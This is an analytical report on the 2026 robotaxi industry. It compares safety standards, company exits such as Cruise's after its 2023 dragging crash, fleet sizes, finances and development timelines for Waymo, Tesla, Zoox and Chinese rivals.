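A standard can make the public safer and protect the leader at the same time. In the illustrative example with an exponent of 0.5, lowering the permitted failure rate from 1 to 0.7 per million miles raises the distance a follower must drive from 100 million miles to 204 million. The leader's rate is already 0.61, so it doesn't have to change anything. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would require 400 million miles and shut down the leader too. A leader acting only in its own interest would want a limit just above its failure rate.

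The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. In written testimony for a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo cited ten times fewer serious crashes than human drivers and an independent audit of its safety work. In its own testimony, Tesla cited 5.1 million miles between major collisions with its supervised software, compared with a US average of 699,000, as Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports. A rule that required a long driverless record would favour Waymo, while one that accepted supervised miles would favour Tesla. Waymo has the better argument, because Tesla's figure leaves out every mistake a driver caught in time to prevent a collision.

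Waymo's argument for particular equipment is weaker. It calls combining cameras, lidar and radar "indispensable" and recommends detailed maps and a separate system to check the car's planned path. Each may well prevent crashes, but a rule requiring lidar would exclude a camera-only car even if it crashed less often than Waymo's. A limit on crashes would exclude that car only if it crashed too often. Morrison says NHTSA wants to keep performance requirements and remove "design-restricting elements", though he was talking about parts such as brake pedals, not sensors.

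Deaths are too rare for a new company to prove a low death rate before it starts operating, so regulators will probably need some equipment and testing requirements as well as performance rules. When a company proposes a requirement, regulators could ask it to publish evidence that the requirement prevents crashes, and let rivals use a different method if they can show the same result.

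## How leaders and followers have fared

If reliability improves slowly in the later stages of development, followers could run out of money before their cars are safe enough to drive alone, leaving the leader with the market to itself. They could also build on the leader's work and start driverless service in less time than the leader took. Since 2020, three of the best-funded followers have given up, while six others have reached some form of driverless service.

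### Three exits

| Company | How it ended | Money | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Uber sold it to Aurora in December 2020 | About $2.5 billion spent, according to The Information | Uber was cutting losses to become profitable |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen closed it in October 2022 | $3.6 billion pledged in cash and assets; Ford wrote off $2.7 billion | Ford expected profits to be a long way off |
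| Cruise | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 | More than $10 billion spent | The time and money needed to expand, and growing competition |

In March 2018, Uber's test cars were struggling to drive 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, according to internal documents that the New York Times obtained, while Waymo's most recent figure in California was about 5,600 miles per disengagement. That month an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber resumed testing nine months later, but sold the unit to Aurora in 2020 and invested $400 million in the company as part of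 the deal.

Argo's exit is weaker evidence about reliability. Argo had started driving without safety drivers in Miami and Austin only five months before it closed, with employees as passengers. Ford said that Argo had failed to attract new investors, and moved its own spending to driver assistance. Ford may have been right that profits were far off even if Argo's cars were improving steadily.

Pony AI faced the same shortage of capital in 2022. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Peng Jun, told staff that the main goal was to stay alive. Trucking helped it survive: revenue from trucking rose from $22.4 million in 2022 to $40.4 million in 2024, while robotaxi revenue fell from $9.0 million to $7.3 million. Zoox instead had the backing of Amazon, which bought it for $1.3 billion in June 2020, according to *Robotaxi Service Expansion*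 (2026). The followers that survived the slow years had sources of money other than robotaxi fares.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Market Street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, and stopped with her underneath it.

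Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as another vehicle hitting the car from the side. It usually responded to such collisions by pulling the car out of traffic, so the car drove on and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that her feet and lower legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

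Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's statements to reporters left it out. In meetings with regulators that day, employees played a video but did not describe the dragging themselves, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and paid a $500,000 fine.

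On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars, and Vogt resigned as chief executive. In December the company dismissed nine senior managers and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. It resumed supervised driving in 2024 but never reopened a public driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the company's robotaxi work in December 2024 and moved the remaining work into driver assistance.

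Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was between 5% and 39%. This was a typical long-tail failure, in which a sequence of events that engineers had not planned for made a safety feature dangerous.

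The repair took about five weeks, so this one fault did not have to end the company. Cruise had wider reliability problems. It had crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo in San Francisco, and in August the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But its failure to disclose the dragging gave regulators a reason to distrust everything else it told them. The suspension left General Motors paying for an expensive company with no driverless service, and after 14 months General Motors stopped funding it.

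The DMV imposed a much narrower ban on Waymo in November 2026, barring its cars from freeways but letting the city service continue. Nobody was hurt in the incidents behind that ban, so the cases are not equivalent, but an operator that regulators still trust has a better chance of keeping the parts of its service that work.

### Market positions in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in autumn 2026 and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report relayed in UA.News' *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles* (2026). Tesla's driverless mileage is the company's own claim, relayed in UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Zoox has carried the public since 2025 but only began charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US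 cities*. The Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) gives Zoox's passenger total.

Chinese companies define their totals more broadly. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) counts buses and street sweepers as well as robotaxis in the company's fleet. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) gives the size of its robotaxi fleet, not the number of robotaxis on the road without a driver on a given day. The distances that 杨 (2026) reports for Baidu in *百度Q3财报* are for autonomous driving and may include trips with a safety driver.

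Aurora runs trucks, so its fleet is not comparable with any of these. Its figures come from *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) and RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

| Company | Fleet | Where | Use | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 robotaxis (autumn 2026) | 15 US metropolitan areas | Over 500,000 paid rides a week | $16 billion of equity in February 2026 and $5 billion of debt in the autumn |
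| Tesla | – | Parts of six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida without a driver; Bay Area with one | Nearly 2 million driverless miles by 30 September | $787 million quarterly profit for the whole company |
| Zoox | – | San Francisco and Las Vegas; 12 US locations including test sites | Over 1 million passengers in all, most of them free | Amazon subsidiary |
| Baidu | Over 1,000 driverless cars (May 2025) | 30 cities including test sites (October) | 34 million autonomous km in the third quarter | Part of Baidu |
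| Pony AI | 2,768 robotaxis (30 September) | Target of 20 cities by the end of the year | $17.8 million of robotaxi revenue in the third quarter | $1.15 billion in cash and investments |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 robotaxis among 4,100 vehicles (31 October) | Business in 13 countries | 21 rides per robotaxi per day in China | RMB 4.66 billion, or about $700 million |
| Aurora | More than 20 driverless trucks built or in service (December) | US freight routes | $3 million of revenue in the third quarter | Over $1 billion |

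Waymo's lead is largest in the United States. Its cars average about 18 rides a day each, slightly fewer than WeRide reports in China, so Waymo provides more rides because its fleet is larger. Pony AI and WeRide each have more than half as many robotaxis as Waymo. Baidu drove about 21 million autonomous miles in the third quarter, compared with Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles a quarter.

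These Chinese companies have grown without having to take passengers from Waymo, which does not operate in China. They may compete with Waymo more directly in Europe. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027, and WeRide obtained a national permit to test there in September 2026 with Uber and another partner.

Pony AI and WeRide both say that their robotaxis in Guangzhou now earn more than they cost to run, excluding research and head-office costs. Both companies still lose money overall. Pony's reserves fell by $52 million in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). At that pace, they would last more than five years. WeRide's position is less clear. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) calculates that its cash and short-term investments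 fell by RMB 2.47 billion in nine months. The remainder would last 17 months at that pace, but WeRide's finance chief says the company has enough for more than four years. One-off uses of cash may account for some of the fall, but WeRide did not publish its operating cash flow.

Aurora is furthest from covering its costs, and lost $234 million in the third quarter. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reported that the company planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026. It had a little over 20 at the start of December, and would reach only about 100 by adding 20 a week.

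Pony's insurance costs offer some outside evidence about its reliability. The company says that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so their prices are more informative than a company's description of its own safety. But premiums also depend on repair costs and competition between insurers, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean a lower crash rate.

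### From the first driverless test to paid service

If followers can reuse the leader's knowledge, they should get from a first driverless test to a paid service faster than the leader did. The table gives approximate dates from company announcements. It includes Cruise because the company reached service before it failed.

| Company | Project began | First driverless test on public roads | Paid driverless service | Test to service | Total time |
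|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | October 2017 | October 2020 | 3 years | 12 years |
| Cruise | 2013 | December 2020 | June 2022 | 1.5 years | 9 years |
| Baidu | 2013 | Late 2020 | August 2022 | About 2 years | 9 years |
| Pony AI | 2016 | Mid-2021 | July 2023 | About 2 years | 7 years |
| WeRide | 2017 | July 2020 | February 2025 | 4.6 years | 8 years |
| Aurora | 2017 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Weeks | 8 years |
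| Zoox | 2014 | February 2023 | August 2026 | 3.5 years | 12 years |
| Tesla | 2016 | December 2025 | Early 2026 | Months at most | 9 years |

Waymo's interval here starts when it began regular testing with an empty driver's seat. Counting from 2015, when it gave one blind passenger a driverless ride in Austin, would make the interval five years.

Most followers took less time than Waymo to go from driverless testing to driverless service, but this interval is a poor measure of how fast they learned, because a company can shorten it by doing more supervised testing first. Aurora's interval is almost zero because it began paid deliveries as soon as it removed the driver. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, so even the date its driverless service began is debatable.

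Permits can also lengthen the interval. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, 2.6 years after its first driverless test, but its cars have no steering wheel, so it needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides. The exemption came in July 2026 and covers up to 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). Nearly a year of Zoox's delay was therefore due more to the rules on vehicle design and fares than to the reliability of its software.

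Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, but Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that Tesla self-certified the car instead of requesting an exemption, and that NHTSA opened an investigation within hours of the first paid rides. Tesla still expanded to Dallas, where the Cybercab began carrying the public on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

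Total time is harder for a company to manipulate. The seven followers took a median of nine years to reach service, about a quarter less than Waymo's twelve. Even this exaggerates what followers gained, because the table leaves out those that never reached service. Argo, for example, closed after six years, and Uber sold its unit after less than six.

Differences in where and when companies operate distort both measures. A company could beat Waymo's time in the table by choosing an easier place to start. Waymo's first public service covered wide suburban streets around Chandler, Arizona. Cruise began charging passengers in part of San Francisco late at night, at up to 30 mph. Those streets were harder to drive than Chandler's but much emptier than during the day. Tesla's zones cover only parts of cities, and its cars mostly use slow roads and avoid the more complicated areas. Aurora's trucks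 drive mainly on freeways, where they meet fewer pedestrians but need much longer to stop.

The speed of a fleet's expansion does not settle the question either, because it depends on how much risk the company and its regulators will accept as well as on how good the software is. Tesla reached its first million driverless miles about eight months after it began driverless rides, whereas Waymo took more than two years from opening to the public. Cruise also covered its first million in well under a year of paid service, but it lost its permits eight months later.

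Pony AI's work in Zagreb is a better sign that experience transfers. It began a ride service there in April 2026 and was carrying invited passengers without a driver in September. Five months is a short time to reach that stage in a new country, but the service had covered only about 125,000 miles by the end of October, a distance human drivers would often cover without an injury crash.

### The dispute over supervised miles

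Tesla hopes to reach driverless service sooner by learning from cars that customers drive. By early 2026 those customers had driven more than 8 billion miles with its supervised software. Musk said in January that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of data, because of the long tail of rare situations. A dangerous situation that arises once every billion miles would have occurred about eight times in Tesla's 8 billion. Waymo had a 24% chance of meeting it even once in its 271 million driverless miles.

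Tesla does not necessarily learn from every situation its cars encounter, because the driver may intervene first and someone has to recognise that the recording is worth studying. Tesla still has an enormous advantage in the amount of driving it can learn from, and its customers pay for that driving. At the earlier illustrative price of $50 an hour for a car and a test driver, driving 8 billion miles at 30 mph would cost about $13 billion.

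In August 2026, Waymo dismissed driver assistance as a "false summit" and argued that driving without a human exposes problems that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". During the San Francisco power cut, for example, safety drivers would have driven the cars through the dark intersections, and Waymo might never have discovered that its remote staff could not keep up with the requests.

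Both companies have money at stake. Rules that required driverless miles would favour Waymo. Tesla sells the supervised software, and its customer fleet would lose much of its value if supervised miles were a poor substitute for driverless ones. Tesla also has less money to spare for a test fleet than its size suggests, since its profit fell by 43% in the third quarter.

Other companies' histories suggest that a company can reach driverless service with or without supervised customer cars. WeRide has supplied carmakers with more than 100,000 driver-assistance systems while running robotaxis. Pony AI left that business in 2024, partly because its partners' cars had not sold in large numbers, and now has a slightly larger robotaxi fleet than WeRide. Waymo and Zoox reached driverless service with their own test cars.

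Supervised results can also rank companies misleadingly. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives California's figures for the year to late 2025, when Zoox's test cars averaged about 60,700 miles between disengagements and Waymo's about 19,200. The gap is poor evidence that Zoox's software was three times as reliable, because Waymo's test drivers were probably working on harder problems.

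Tesla could disprove the strong version of Waymo's claim by matching Waymo's injury-crash rate over tens of millions of driverless miles, on similar streets and at similar times of day. It would have to publish its mileage by city, which it had not done when it announced its first million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If Waymo is right, Tesla will keep adding billions of supervised miles while its driverless cars either stay in small, easy zones or crash more often outside them.

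Recent evidence on Tesla's progress is mixed. Its total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 miles in late July to nearly 2 million by the end of September. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to have stopped using monitors. But Musk had promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, in some areas, by the end of 2025. Tesla now says this may start in the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join its robotaxi network within its existing zones. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, hopes to solve the safety problems behind those limits next year. Tesla has shown that a system developed through supervised driving can drive passengers without supervision on selected streets, but not yet that the same approach can handle most of a city at Waymo's crash rate.

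### Followers that license a general driving model

A follower can also buy its driving software. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, trains a single network intended to work across many vehicles and countries, and licenses it to carmakers such as Nissan. Nvidia supplies chips, sensor designs and driving models to Mercedes-Benz, Lucid and others. Uber gave up developing its own driving software in 2020 and plans instead to offer robotaxis from several such suppliers, including Wayve and Nuro.

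Licensing spreads the cost of development over many customers. If ten carmakers split the cost of a $1 billion model equally, each pays $100 million, and the supplier can use failures in any of their cars to improve the software for all of them. The model must generalise well, because the supplier has to support different sensors, braking systems and local road rules. Data ownership can also cause problems if a carmaker doesn't want its recordings to help a competitor.

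Many of these partnerships begin with driver assistance, so, as with Tesla's fleet, it is unclear whether their systems can drive without supervision. A carmaker can sell a licensed system at Level 2 long before anyone has shown that it can. The strongest evidence for this route would be a single model that reached a low driverless crash rate in several cities, in vehicles from different manufacturers, with little extra training in each city.

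Waymo and the Chinese companies are moving partway towards this model. Chinese operators often supply the technology abroad while local partners own and run the cars, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. This reduces the capital a follower needs, but the supplier still has to pay to develop the software. Baidu now supplements its road data with a simulator that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, less than the roughly 370,000 autonomous km a day that its real cars averaged in the third quarter.

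### Did leaving the freeways narrow Waymo's lead?

Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 affected its most important markets. The five areas with freeway service had at least 3,100 of the roughly 3,600 cars that Bloomberg could assign to particular cities, based on Bloomberg estimates relayed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

The withdrawal removed a service that Waymo's American rivals mostly did not offer. Tesla's driverless cars largely avoid highways, and Zoox began with short urban trips. Waymo therefore lost an advantage on longer trips, particularly to airports, but its rivals did not become more reliable. Waymo kept operating in all 15 metropolitan areas, where it had been adding nearly 250 square miles of service in late October, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*.

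Waymo's lead over Tesla in experience on city streets is still growing in absolute terms. If Waymo added 50 million miles in the third quarter, its total reached about 320 million by the end of September, when Tesla had nearly 2 million. Even if losing freeway trips cut Waymo's mileage by a fifth, it would drive about 40 million miles a quarter, compared with about 3 million for Tesla at its September pace.

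Tesla was already catching up in relative terms before the withdrawal. Waymo's total was about 750 times Tesla's in late July and about 160 times in late September. If both companies' failure rates followed the same power law with an exponent of 0.5, that change alone would have reduced Tesla's failure rate from 27 times Waymo's to 13 times. Tesla hasn't published enough crash data to show that it follows that curve, but its faster percentage growth is a more plausible threat to Waymo's lead than a temporary loss of freeway driving.

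A long suspension would be more serious. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety, so it can keep working on construction zones. But California's order also bars it from testing driverless cars there, so it loses the driverless freeway miles it considers essential. If the ban lasts for years, a rival could win the airport business first. In California that rival is unlikely to be Tesla or Zoox soon, since Tesla still has a safety driver in every Bay Area car and Zoox has only just begun carrying employees and their friends in Santa Monica.
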